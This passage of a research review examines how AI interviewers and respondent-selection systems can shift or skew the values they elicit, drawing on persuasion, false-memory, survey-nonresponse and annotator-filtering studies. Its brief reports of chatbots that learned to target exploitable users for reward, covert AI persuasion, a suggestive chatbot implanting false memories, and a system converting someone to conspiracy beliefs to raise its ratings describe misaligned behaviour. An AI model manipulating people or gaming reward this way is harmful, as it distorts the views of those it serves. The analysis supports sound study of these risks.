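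The interview may not have caused the whole difference, because the AI-first version was also worded differently. It opened by asking what people thought "of the idea that undocumented immigrants should be allowed to stay", while the other versions opened with a statement to agree or disagree with. After the conversation, it asked people to summarise their thoughts now that they had "discussed this and thought it through". The interviewer also had instructions to find out whether people were open to counter-arguments, which may have prompted some to reconsider.

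Acquiescence is another possible explanation. Supporting the immigration proposal meant agreeing with a statement, and people may agree more readily after a friendly conversation. The tariff question asked for a rating from very good to very bad, a format less open to this tendency. The experiment did not test this explanation, and the two issues differ in many other ways.

A second comparison avoids the problem of different wording by having people answer the fixed questions again, after some questions about personality and politics. Even some people who had seen only the fixed questions changed their answers. The table shows how much more often than this group people changed their answers after each kind of follow-up, and how much further they moved from the middle of the scale.

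| Follow-up | Issue | Additional people who changed their answer | Additional movement away from the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI interview | Immigration | 13 percentage points | 0.064 points |
| AI interview | Tariffs | 8 percentage points | 0.045 points |
| "Why do you hold this position?" | Immigration | 6 percentage points | 0.057 points |
| "Why do you hold this position?" | Tariffs | 3 percentage points | 0.024 points |

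The AI interview changed more answers than the fixed "why?" question did, but the movement towards the extremes was tiny in both cases. On immigration, for example, a shift of 0.064 points is equivalent to about six more people in every hundred moving one step towards an extreme. The fixed question had a similar polarising tendency, although its effects were small enough to be due to chance. Much of the polarisation may therefore come from having to give reasons, whoever asks for them. People who have just stated a position may look mainly for reasons that support it.

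The interviews also affected the reasons people gave. On average, people gave the AI about 0.7 more reasons per issue than they gave in reply to the fixed "why?". Supporters of tariffs were more likely to mention domestic production if the AI interview came after the fixed question, and more likely to mention protecting jobs if it came before. Likewise, a hospital that asked people to explain their choices could draw different conclusions about their values depending on when it asked, even if the choices were the same.

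Austin and colleagues used a language model to check whether the AI interviewer followed its instructions. The AI broke a rule in about half of the interviews, nearly always by asking two questions at once. The checker flagged it for correcting respondents in about 6% of interviews and for pushing back against their opinions in about 5%, and a closer look suggested that even these figures were too high. Open bias therefore seems unlikely to explain the results. Respondents left about six positive comments about the AI for every negative one, so a hospital that relied on complaints to detect influence would have missed these effects.

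The researchers also looked for groups that were especially susceptible. Of 588 comparisons, only 22 had a 95% interval that excluded zero, fewer than the roughly 29 expected by chance. This gives no reason to think the effects were confined to one kind of person.

### Value priorities after a conversation

Opinions on immigration and tariffs depend partly on beliefs about the economy. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) measured values more directly. In a standard questionnaire, respondents read descriptions of people with various goals and rated how similar they were to each person, from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). The descriptions covered personal goals, such as achievement, power and independence, and social goals, such as caring for others, security and tradition. The researchers subtracted the average score for social goals from the average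 score for personal ones, so a positive result meant that someone prioritized personal goals.

The 200 American participants each completed three rounds. In each round, they read a real dilemma, wrote advice for the person facing it, and answered a different third of the questionnaire. In one dilemma, a person had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where their partner wanted to live.

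Only the second round involved AI. Before writing their advice, 150 participants talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to help people reason without recommending a decision or advocating any values. The other 50 participants used the same interface to read a fixed text that AI models had written from considerations already present in the dilemma.

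All four groups gave slightly more priority to social goals in the first round, with average scores between −0.29 and −0.47. After the conversations, the averages of all three AI groups moved to the personal side. Compared with the group that read the text, the shift was 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Measuring the AI groups' values just after the conversations would therefore have led to the opposite conclusion about their priorities from measuring them before.

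The increase came mainly from goals such as achievement and power. Participants did not report caring much less about other people.

The shift had faded by the end of the third round, which took about six minutes. The differences from the reading group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was statistically significant. But the third round also used a new dilemma, so the shift may have faded because the subject changed as well as because time passed. The study does not show what participants would have said if they had gone back to the dilemma they discussed with the AI.

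The conversations also took a median of 3.7 minutes longer than reading the text. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of talking to an AI from the effect of spending more time thinking. They suggest that the models may have passed on a Western emphasis on personal achievement, which earlier research has found in the models' output. The shifts were similar across three companies' models, which fits this explanation, but longer reflection on the dilemmas could also have caused them.

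An interviewer would usually supply less material than these models did. Every conversation began with a scripted message asking the AI for the main considerations, so the AI chose which ones to raise. Participants then reused words and ideas from their own conversations in the advice they wrote. A hospital chatbot would do something similar if it listed reasons for and against prioritizing waiting time before asking for a person's view.

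Participants rated all three models favourably, and their ratings did not significantly predict how far their values shifted. Rahman and colleagues therefore recommend that systems that elicit values also measure them before the conversation, independently of it, or after a delay.

Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether a model can influence people when it is not instructed to. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) reports that spoken conversations with a language model shifted people's opinions even when the model had no instruction to persuade, especially among people who initially disagreed with it. A study by Teng and colleagues, reviewed by Rahman and colleagues, found that five-minute chats designed to shift moral judgments still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. But the neutral chats were about other topics, so they do not show what happens when a neutral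 AI discusses the moral question itself.

People can also talk themselves into a value if the questions all favour it. The same review describes experiments that asked participants to analyse their reasons for holding a particular value. One 30-minute session aimed at making people care more about others had effects that were still detectable four weeks later. A questioner that only asked why waiting in turn matters could have a similar effect without making any argument.

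### What GATE's null result can rule out

In the 2023 GATE experiment, GPT-4 questioned people about articles, e-mail addresses and stealing bread, and Li and colleagues found no sign that its questions influenced people's views. They checked for this out of concern that a learning system might make people easier to predict. For each test case, they compared the share of people who answered "yes" after GPT-4's questions with the share who did so after writing down their own preferences. The two shares were generally close.

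The groups were too small to reveal modest effects on moral views. In the bread-stealing part, 30 people wrote down their preferences and 91 answered one of three kinds of question from GPT-4, in groups of 30 or 31. If half the people in two groups of 30 would say yes, the standard error of the difference between the groups is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference has to be about 2.8 times as large, or 36 points. Combining all 91 people who answered GPT-4's questions reduces this to about 29 points.

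The immigration shift in the experiment by Austin and colleagues was much smaller, equivalent to about 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly. Detecting a shift of that size would take roughly 800 people per group. Each GATE participant judged several test cases, so averaging over the cases could reveal a smaller shift if the questions moved every judgment in the same direction. Averaging would not help if GPT-4 made people more accepting of theft in some cases and less accepting in others.

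The comparison would also miss two kinds of change. First, people in the comparison group spent up to five minutes explaining their own preferences in writing, which could have changed their views too. If writing had the same effect as answering questions, the two groups would still match. Second, the comparison used group totals, so opposite changes could cancel out. If five people changed from yes to no and another five from no to yes, the share of yes answers would stay the same.

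GATE's result is therefore evidence against short interviews with GPT-4 having a large, consistent effect on people's views. It does not contradict the two later experiments, which detected smaller shifts using larger groups or repeated measurements of the same people.

### Leading questions and false memories

In all of these experiments, the researchers tried to keep the AI neutral. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories in Witness Interviews* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) used a deliberately suggestive AI instead. The study's 200 participants watched a video of a robbery, and some then answered questions about it, five of which were misleading. One implied that the robbers had arrived by car, although they had come on foot.

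The misleading questions came from a written survey, a chatbot with a fixed script, or a chatbot based on a language model. The researchers told the language model to agree with people's answers and reinforce them. A control group did not receive these questions. Afterwards, the researchers tested everyone's memory of the video.

The language model produced more than three times as many false memories as the control condition and 1.7 times as many as the survey. It misled people in 36% of their answers to the misleading questions. A week later, the number of false memories was about the same, so the questions had affected more than people's answers during the interview.

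The comparison with the survey suggests that both an AI's questions and its reactions to answers can matter. Someone who accepts a false suggestion may feel surer of it when the interviewer confirms it and adds detail. An AI interviewing someone about their values could reinforce an answer in the same way by replying that it is thoughtful to consider how long a patient has waited. In the small comparison in the last section, GPT-4 gave respondents this kind of praise despite instructions to stay neutral.

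The researchers could check people's memories against the video, but a hospital has no recording of what someone thought about kidney allocation before the interview. The experiment shows that suggestive questions from a chatbot can have lasting effects on memory, but it does not show how large the effects would be on moral views.

### How far an AI can move people by arguing

There are more experiments on AI persuasion than on AI interviewing, and they are larger. They show how far an AI can shift people's views when it tries to, which gives some idea of what a badly designed AI interviewer could do.

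*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. People in the United Kingdom rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuader | Shift compared with the control group | AI's additional shift |
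|---|---|---|
| Randomly selected members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the issues and prepared in advance. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written in their place.

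The AI seems to persuade better than the debaters because it provides more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of claims was a very good predictor of how far people's views shifted, and a better one than the number of accurate claims. Persuasion therefore seems to depend on how many claims people read, whether or not they are true.

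*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested the role of information by changing an AI's instructions. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they believed, explained their reasons, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and then discussed the theory with the AI.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| The AI uses evidence and reasoning to persuade | 10.9 points |
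| The AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 points |
| The AI gives shorter replies | 13.8 points |
| The AI's aim to persuade is disclosed beforehand | 9.1 points |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Only the version without evidence differed clearly from the first version. In a second experiment, a single message written for the participant had about 79% of the effect of a conversation, so most of the effect did not require back-and-forth.

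The experiment could not detect differences between versions smaller than about 6 or 7 points, which may explain why disclosing the AI's aim seemed to make no difference. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), which studied political issues, reports that disclosing persuasive intent did reduce persuasion, by an estimated 2 points or more on each of 60 British policy issues.

### What carries over from arguing to asking

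An interviewer that asks short, open questions makes few factual claims, so it lacks the main source of the AI's advantage. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, human persuaders sometimes relied on stories, their partner's values, or open questions and careful listening. The conversations that used these methods were no more persuasive than fact-based ones. The researchers grouped the methods together, so the result does not show how much the questions contributed.

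In most versions of Costello and colleagues' experiment, people explained the evidence for their belief before rating it. In one version they rated it first, and their ratings averaged 82.5 points, compared with 80.5 for people who explained first. The difference could easily be due to chance. A single request to explain a strongly held belief therefore seems to change it little, if at all, on its own. This fits the small effects of the fixed "why?" question on opinions about immigration and tariffs.

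The 3.8-point fall without evidence is a poor estimate of how much questions change belief, because the AI still told people that the theory was false and used more stories and appeals to empathy. Belief also fell by 1.4 points in a control group that talked to an AI about an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, so the arguments may not have caused all of the fall.

An AI interviewer regains the advantage of information when it starts explaining things. Before asking about kidneys, a hospital's chatbot might explain how long patients usually wait, how long a transplant lasts and what happens to people who don't receive one. The conspiracy experiment suggests that such explanations can change views whether or not the AI intends to persuade. Telling the AI not to persuade is therefore a weak safeguard if it chooses which facts to mention. Questions can also contain facts, as in "Given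 that some patients die after years on the list, how much should waiting time count?"

The size of the effect on moral views is hard to predict because they differ from conspiracy beliefs in two ways. Evidence can contradict a conspiracy theory's factual claims, but no fact about transplants settles how to weigh a long wait against years of life, so information should change moral views less. But the participants held their conspiracy beliefs strongly, with an average rating above 80, while many people have never considered kidney allocation. Someone without a settled view may need much less information, or only a suggestive question, to form one.

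The setting also matters. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of that group had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. The eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points.

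Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force their users into persuasive conversations. This protection is weaker in an interview, where the respondent has already agreed to discuss the topic and the interviewer decides how long to spend on it. In this respect, an interview about kidney allocation is more like the open conversation than the eight weeks of ordinary use. But an interviewer that steers people without telling them is also like the covert chatbot. The experiment did not test covert influence in a conversation devoted to one topic, so we cannot tell from it which similarity matters more.

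Most of the effect of persuasion fades with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. But if the hospital's system records people's values at the end of the conversation, it captures them when the influence is strongest, and it can go on ranking patients by those answers long after the respondents have returned to their earlier views.

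## How the choice of respondents changes the result

A system can ask fair questions, avoid influencing people's views and still get the wrong result, because the people who answer may differ from those who don't. In the career example, the child chose a goal by choosing which parent to ask. A system that gains nothing from any particular answer can accidentally have the same effect if it favours compliant respondents, who are easy to collect data from.

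Compliant respondents reply quickly, finish the session, agree with one another, answer consistently and fit the response model. Developers treat each of these as a sign of good data, usually for a sensible reason, but each can also exclude people with something different to say:

| What the respondent does | Why developers value it | Whom it may exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Replies quickly to an invitation | Saves time and money | People who are ill, busy or caring for someone |
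| Finishes the session | Leaves no gaps in the data | People who find the questions upsetting or confusing |
| Agrees with other respondents | Suggests that people understood the task | People with minority views |
| Gives the same answer twice | Suggests care and a stable view | People who find the choice very close |
| Fits the response model | Makes answers easier to predict | People who use thresholds or other rules the model lacks |

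*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists agreement between annotators as one check developers can use to validate their data. It also raises the question of whether developers should remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. Developers answer such questions in very different ways, and often explain their reasoning only partly or not at all.

### Information per invitation

A system can come to favour compliant people just by trying to learn efficiently. Suppose the hospital's system can invite a retired teacher or a patient on dialysis. The teacher replies to 60% of invitations and 90% of the time picks the kidney patient who fits their values. The dialysis patient is often exhausted, replies to 30%, and 80% of the time picks the one who does.

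By the information-gain formula, the best possible two-option question yields 0.53 bits if the teacher answers and 0.28 bits if the dialysis patient does. Multiplying by the chance of a reply gives the expected information from each invitation:

Teacher: 0.6 × 0.53 ≈ 0.32 bits

Dialysis patient: 0.3 × 0.28 ≈ 0.08 bits

An invitation to the teacher is worth almost four times as much, so a system that ranks people this way will mostly invite people like the teacher. The calculation does not include what either of them thinks about kidneys and treats their answers as interchangeable, which is a mistake if dialysis patients see the question differently.

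### How far the result can shift

Survey researchers have a formula for the resulting error. A person's response propensity is the probability that they reply if invited. If researchers simply average the replies, then

Bias ≈ Cov(response propensity, view) / mean response propensity

The variable for the view equals 1 for people who hold it and 0 for everyone else. The covariance, Cov, is positive if people who hold the view are more likely than others to reply, and negative if they are less likely.

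Suppose 60% of the public think waiting time should matter most, and 30% of them reply when invited. Among the other 40% of the public, 60% reply. If a hospital invites 1,000 people, it gets 180 replies from those who favour waiting time and 240 from the rest. Only about 43% of the 420 replies favour waiting time, although most of the public does.

The formula gives the same result. The mean propensity is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42. The average of propensity times view is 0.18, and the product of their averages is 0.42 × 0.6 = 0.252, so the covariance is 0.18 − 0.252 = −0.072. The bias is −0.072 / 0.42 ≈ −0.17, which puts the estimate about 17 percentage points below the true 60%.

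Tourangeau (2021), in *Science and survey management*, writes the covariance between people's likelihood of replying and their view as the correlation between the two multiplied by the standard deviation of each. The bias therefore disappears if everyone is equally likely to reply, or if people's likelihood of replying is uncorrelated with their view.

A system that chooses whom to invite can add to this bias. If it learns who tends to reply and is twice as likely to invite people from the more responsive group, the view's share falls further, to 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48), or about 27%.

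As with wording effects, collecting more replies in the same way reduces only the random error, so the hospital becomes more confident in the wrong figure.

The French government's website compar:IA lets visitors compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for one. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, all from unpaid volunteers. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *compar:IA* that self-selection influences these preferences. Science and education account for almost a third of the prompts, perhaps because schools and universities use the site heavily. Visitors don't need an account, which makes taking part easier but leaves the team knowing little about who voted.

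Such information would allow a partial correction. If older people reply more often, researchers can give each younger person's answer more weight. But this works only if the people who reply resemble those in their age group who don't. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) reports that Americans who volunteer are more likely than others to answer surveys, even among people with similar demographic characteristics, so standard weighting still overestimates volunteering. A hospital that asks for unpaid help with moral questions may likewise get too many of its answers from people who highly value helping others.

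### Chasing more replies

An obvious remedy is to persuade more people to reply. In the kidney example, the effect depends on who they are:

| Strategy | Reply rate of people who favour waiting time | Reply rate of everyone else | Overall reply rate | Share of replies favouring waiting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 30% | 60% | 42% | 43% |
| Pursue the more responsive group | 30% | 90% | 54% | 33% |
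| Pursue the less responsive group | 50% | 60% | 54% | 56% |
| Stop early with the more responsive group | 30% | 30% | 30% | 60% |

Two of the strategies raise the reply rate to 54%, but one increases the error and the other nearly removes it. The most accurate survey has the lowest reply rate. If the hospital rewarded its system for replies, the system would pursue whichever group was easier to persuade, probably the more responsive one. The National Research Council warns of the same problem with human interviewers, because those given a response-rate target may conclude that they should concentrate on the remaining people who are most likely to agree.

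*An Experiment on Improving Response Rates* (Merkle and Edelman, 2009) describes a case in which a higher response rate came with more bias. In November 1997, exit pollsters in New Jersey and New York City approached voters in 80 randomly chosen precincts. In 53 of them, interviewers had extra advice on persuading reluctant voters and carried a colourful folder that described the survey as short and confidential. The response rate was 55% with the folder and 50% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

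The researchers checked the answers against election results. Without the folder, the poll understated the Democrats' lead by 2 points on average, an error small enough to be due to chance. With the folder, it overstated their lead by 7.6 points, and the difference between the two methods was statistically significant. Something about the new approach appealed more to Democrats, but the researchers could not tell what. They first suspected the news organisations' logos on the folder. A later experiment found no effect of the logos, though this does not rule one out in the 1997 poll. The typical error in a single precinct did not grow, but the errors now leaned in one direction, so they would no longer cancel out when the pollsters combined the precincts. A hospital has no election result to check against and would have seen only the higher response rate.

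A survey's response rate still gives some indication of its bias. The National Research Council cites Groves and Peytcheva's analysis of 59 studies, which found very little correlation between nonresponse and bias. Tourangeau and a colleague reanalysed the same data and found a correlation of only −0.19 between a survey's response rate and the bias of individual results. When they compared each survey's average bias with its response rate, giving more weight to surveys with more results, the correlation was −0.40. A low response rate is therefore a reason to suspect the survey as a whole, but a poor guide to whether a particular result is wrong. In one comparison the National Research Council describes, a survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one with 50% gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 questions and differed by 4 to 8 percentage points on the other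 seven.

### Directing effort to reluctant people

Survey organisations have tried using statistical models to decide which people to pursue, which is close to what an AI recruiter would do. Most of the projects Tourangeau reviews aimed to make different groups equally likely to respond. The gains were modest, and some attempts backfired.

In a Dutch survey of consumer confidence, researchers predicted how easy each person would be to reach and to persuade to take part. They assigned the best telephone interviewers to the people least likely to cooperate and the worst interviewers to the people most likely to cooperate. Response rates became more even across groups and the sample became more representative, although the overall response rate hardly changed.

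In another experiment, interviewers could earn a larger bonus for interviewing people who were predicted to be unlikely to respond. The response rate was 91%, compared with 90% for similar people whose interviewers could earn the ordinary bonus, and the estimated bias was higher. In 16 experiments within an American family survey, managers asked interviewers to prioritize certain people. Those people received significantly more calls in only seven experiments, and their response rate rose significantly in only two.

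Simulations based on Swedish survey records support stopping early with responsive groups. The estimated bias was lowest after 5 to 10 calls, then grew as interviewers kept calling, up to a limit of 30. Ending the calls to each group once half its members had responded would have produced the most balanced sample of the options tested, with over a third fewer calls. Another simulation compared four ways of allocating calls. Pursuing the people most likely to respond gave the least accurate results, but none of the four removed the bias when how likely people were to respond was strongly correlated with their answers.

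The experiments' results were weak partly because interviewers often ignored the instructions. Software would follow them exactly, so a rule for choosing respondents could do more good or more harm than it did in these surveys.

### Removing inconsistent annotators

A developer can also change whose answers count after collecting them, by discarding answers that look unreliable. Ghafouri and colleagues examined the effect of this in two datasets used in RLHF research. In PRISM, people rated language models' replies from 1 to 100. In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100, giving 15,000 ratings.

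They first looked for pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, 36% of 673 pairs were inconsistent. In PRISM, they found inconsistency in 20% of 683 pairs in the main analysis and 55% of about 44,000 pairs in a robustness check. The typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs, and the typical PluriHarms annotator on 37%.

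One person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls, although the requests differed only in their technical wording. The researchers examined 44 PRISM cases where someone had given clearly different ratings to an identical prompt and reply. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences and four errors such as misreading. Only one seemed to reflect a real view that was still settling. These classifications depend on how the researchers interpreted each person's thinking.

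To study the effect on harm judgments, they used a different measure, the inconsistency ratio. Language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator and theme, the researchers then calculated

Inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance in random sets of that person's ratings

If someone's ratings of self-harm prompts have a variance of 200, and random sets of their ratings have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.25. This person rates self-harm prompts much more alike than prompts in general. A ratio of 1 means the theme makes no difference to how much the ratings vary.

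Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and moves mean ratings by over 13 points on the 100-point scale. Their appendix supports smaller figures. They repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and recorded whether most of them rated it as harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. Compared with draws from all annotators, the majority label changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when they drew only from the more consistent half, and for 11 (7.3%) when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

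The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If the halves are the same size, removing the less consistent one would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, which is a large change for a step that developers may regard as routine cleaning. The change may be larger here than in ordinary data, because PluriHarms deliberately looked for prompts that people disagree about.

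### Noise or a different view

The filter may be removing noise. Someone who rates the same greeting 10 and then 100 has told the developer nothing about their values. Careless answers can also push an average in one direction. If most prompts are harmful and careful people rate them around 80, people who answer at random will average about 50 and pull the result down. Removing the random answers would bring the average closer to what people think.

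The filter may also remove people with a different view. Ratings within a theme can vary because the prompts differ. An annotator who gives 10 to a researcher's question about self-harm and 90 to a request for instructions has high variance within that theme, and so does one who answers at random. People who pay attention to context may also find more of the prompts acceptable, which would explain why annotators with high ratios gave lower harm ratings. In that case, the filter would remove the people who make the finest distinctions and leave a stricter panel.

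We can't tell from the data which explanation is right, because no PluriHarms annotator rated the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, which is evidence against simple carelessness. They also found no separate cluster of bad annotators that a developer could cleanly remove, and they leave open whether filtering annotators would improve a reward model.

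Checking the demographics of the remaining annotators would probably not reveal the change. Age, sex, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in how inconsistent annotators were. A developer could therefore remove half the panel, confirm that the rest had the same mix of ages and political views, and not notice that they judged harm more severely.

The risk is greater with moral dilemmas, where people contradict themselves mostly when they find the choice close. Suppose a hospital asks 100 people to choose between waiting time and years of life. 45 firmly favour waiting time, 15 firmly favour years of life, and 40 find the choice so close that they answer differently on different days. If those 40 split evenly, the result is 65 to 35. Removing them for inconsistency changes the result to 75 to 25 and hides from the hospital that many people found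 the choice very close.

### What counts as a reliable person

Other methods keep every annotator but give some of them less weight. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that each comparison has a true preference that nobody observes directly. Their algorithm estimates these preferences from the annotators' answers, scores each annotator by how often their answers match the estimates, and uses the scores to improve the estimates. It repeats these steps until the estimates stabilize. The researchers report that models trained this way outperform those trained with standard methods.

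The procedure makes sense if people disagree because some of them are careless. But suppose ten people compare kidney patients, all answer consistently, and all agree on half the comparisons. On the other half, six always favour the longer wait and four always favour more years of life. In a simplified version of the method without ties, the algorithm would treat the majority's answers as correct and give the six a reliability of 1 and the four 0.5. On the disputed comparisons, the majority's share of the weight would then rise from 60% to 6 / (6 + 2) = 75%.

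The method reduces the influence of disputed comparisons on training, but never to less than half the maximum. Huang and colleagues add that the true preference is a statistical summary and does not imply a single objectively correct answer. The reliability score still treats people in a consistent minority as if they made many mistakes.

Methods that choose whom to ask often judge reliability by estimated performance. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) reviews several that pick the most useful question and then the annotator estimated to perform best on it. One also favours annotators who charge less. This is an efficient use of money for a task with correct answers, such as identifying a bird in a photograph. For a question about values, a developer first has to decide what good performance would mean.

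Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, give this choice a mathematical form. Their system repeatedly decides whether to act on what it has learned or to pay for an answer from one of several "teachers". Each teacher follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in utility multiplied by the teacher's rationality, β:

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j))))

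Teachers can differ in rationality (β) and cost, but all have the same utility function, U. A teacher with β = 0 answers at random, and one with a very high β almost always picks the better option.

The most rational teacher isn't always the most useful. Whether option i is better by 1 point or by 3, a teacher with a very high β will pick it every time, so the answers don't show how much better it is. A teacher with β = 0.5 would pick it 62% of the time if the gap is 1 point and 82% of the time if it is 3, so repeated answers reveal the size of the gap. An efficient system therefore doesn't always have to prefer consistent people.

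In simulations, the system recommended academic conferences to a student by asking three professors, one of whom answered at random. It did better when it chose which professor to ask than when it was assigned one at random. Freedman and colleagues also applied the method to vaccine trials, where the "teachers" were COVID-19 tests with different costs and accuracies. Assuming a shared goal works well there because every test is designed to detect the same infection, but it works badly in the hospital, where surgeons and patients may want different things. A system that assumed a shared U could treat a patient's disagreement only as error, and might then stop asking patients. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that people's values can differ and leave that problem to other work.

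*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) notes that developers can combine the choice of teacher with existing methods for choosing questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) describes a recent method that selects conversations and annotators together. It also notes that many methods assume a person is equally expert in every context. The PluriHarms results suggest that this assumption is poor for harm judgments. In Ghafouri and colleagues' statistical model, personal traits left some of the variation in inconsistency unexplained. Differences between themes accounted for about half of this remaining variation, and lasting differences between annotators accounted for only about 11%.

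### Choosing people for variety

A system can also choose respondents because they differ from one another. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes work by van der Meer and colleagues that selects annotators to balance perspectives across the population. It also notes that a selection method may have to decide whether to ask a person or a language model. A language model would score higher than any human respondent on most measures of compliance, since it replies at once and always finishes. A system that chose respondents by those measures could therefore ask very few people.

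In *Whom to Query for What*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a system that chooses both the question and the respondents. In each round, it picks the question with the highest expected information gain for the whole group. It then clusters people who are likely to answer similarly and asks the person at the centre of each cluster. A second model uses their answers to predict everyone else's, and the system treats these predictions as data when it chooses the next question.

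The researchers tested the method for choosing respondents on three sets of recorded survey answers, training it on Americans in the South and testing it on Americans in the West. On a national election survey, with 10% of people answering each question, its predictions on new questions after four rounds were 12.6% more accurate than the best alternative's. The largest gains were for people whose answers were hardest to predict. This is good evidence that choosing respondents can make a survey more representative for the same effort.

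However, the system used recorded answers, so everyone it selected had already replied. In a live survey, the hospital would have to replace people who didn't reply. If the system replaced each of them with the nearest person in the cluster who did, compliant people would again represent the others. The error could then spread through the predictions, because each respondent's answers affect the estimates for many people who were never consulted.

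### Evidence from AI recruiters

In a limited search, we found no study that tests whether an AI system comes to favour compliant people when it chooses its own respondents. The argument that it would is based on the calculations above, research with human interviewers, and methods that score annotators by their reliability. The chatbots that learned to target exploitable users show that training can make a model treat people differently according to how much reward it gets from them, but those chatbots did not choose whom to talk to.

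AI systems have begun to help recruit study participants. In *Closing the empirical loop* (2025), an AI system designed psychology experiments and wrote the code that set up a complete draft study on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Humans then launched the study for 288 participants and monitored their messages. In *auto-psych* (2026), software started the data collection itself, with 40 people in each round.

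In the *auto-psych* experiments, researchers set the entry rules and accepted only people with an approval rate of at least 98%, which means that earlier researchers had accepted nearly all their work. This rule selects directly for past compliance. Neither experiment was about moral values, but a system that recruited people to answer value questions could easily inherit the same rule. People below the cut-off never answered, so the data cannot show whether they would have answered differently.

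## Testing and limiting the questioner's influence

If people form their views about kidney allocation while answering, any wording of the question will affect those views. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) conclude from research on framing and question order that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention. They argue that designers cannot remove this influence and should try to govern it. The hospital therefore has to decide what influence it will accept before it can test whether its system stays within those limits.

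### Whose judgment should count

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence by comparing a system with doing nothing. They write θ for everything about a person that affects their evaluations, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, and let it change over time. A system that follows policy π influences the person if

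P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

where π_noop is the policy of never acting. By this definition, a good interview on an unfamiliar moral question counts as influence just as much as a manipulative one. To judge the influence, designers have to choose which version of the person does the judging.

In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would now rate this at −100, but once he believes them, he would rate each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up the ratings he gives at each step will convert him if it has at least three steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

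Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards and find a serious weakness in each:

| Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards turning people into someone easier to please |
| The person at the end | Lets the system change the person first |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early views |
| The person as they would have become without the system | Gives up improvements the system could bring |
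| The person at each moment, with all influence forbidden | May allow little except inaction |
| The person now, ignoring later effects | Some harmful influence pays off at once |
| One version that designers consider correct | Designers have to decide which version that is |
| Every version the person could become | Often allows only inaction |

The last and most cautious standard accepts a policy only if every possible version of the person would consider it at least as good as inaction. For a questioner, inaction means asking nothing, so the hospital would learn nothing. Kanwal and Tran object that inaction always passes this test, so the rule would probably recommend it often.

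Carroll and colleagues suspect that no standard is best in every case. But they point out that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem, and they hope AI systems can too.

### The initial view

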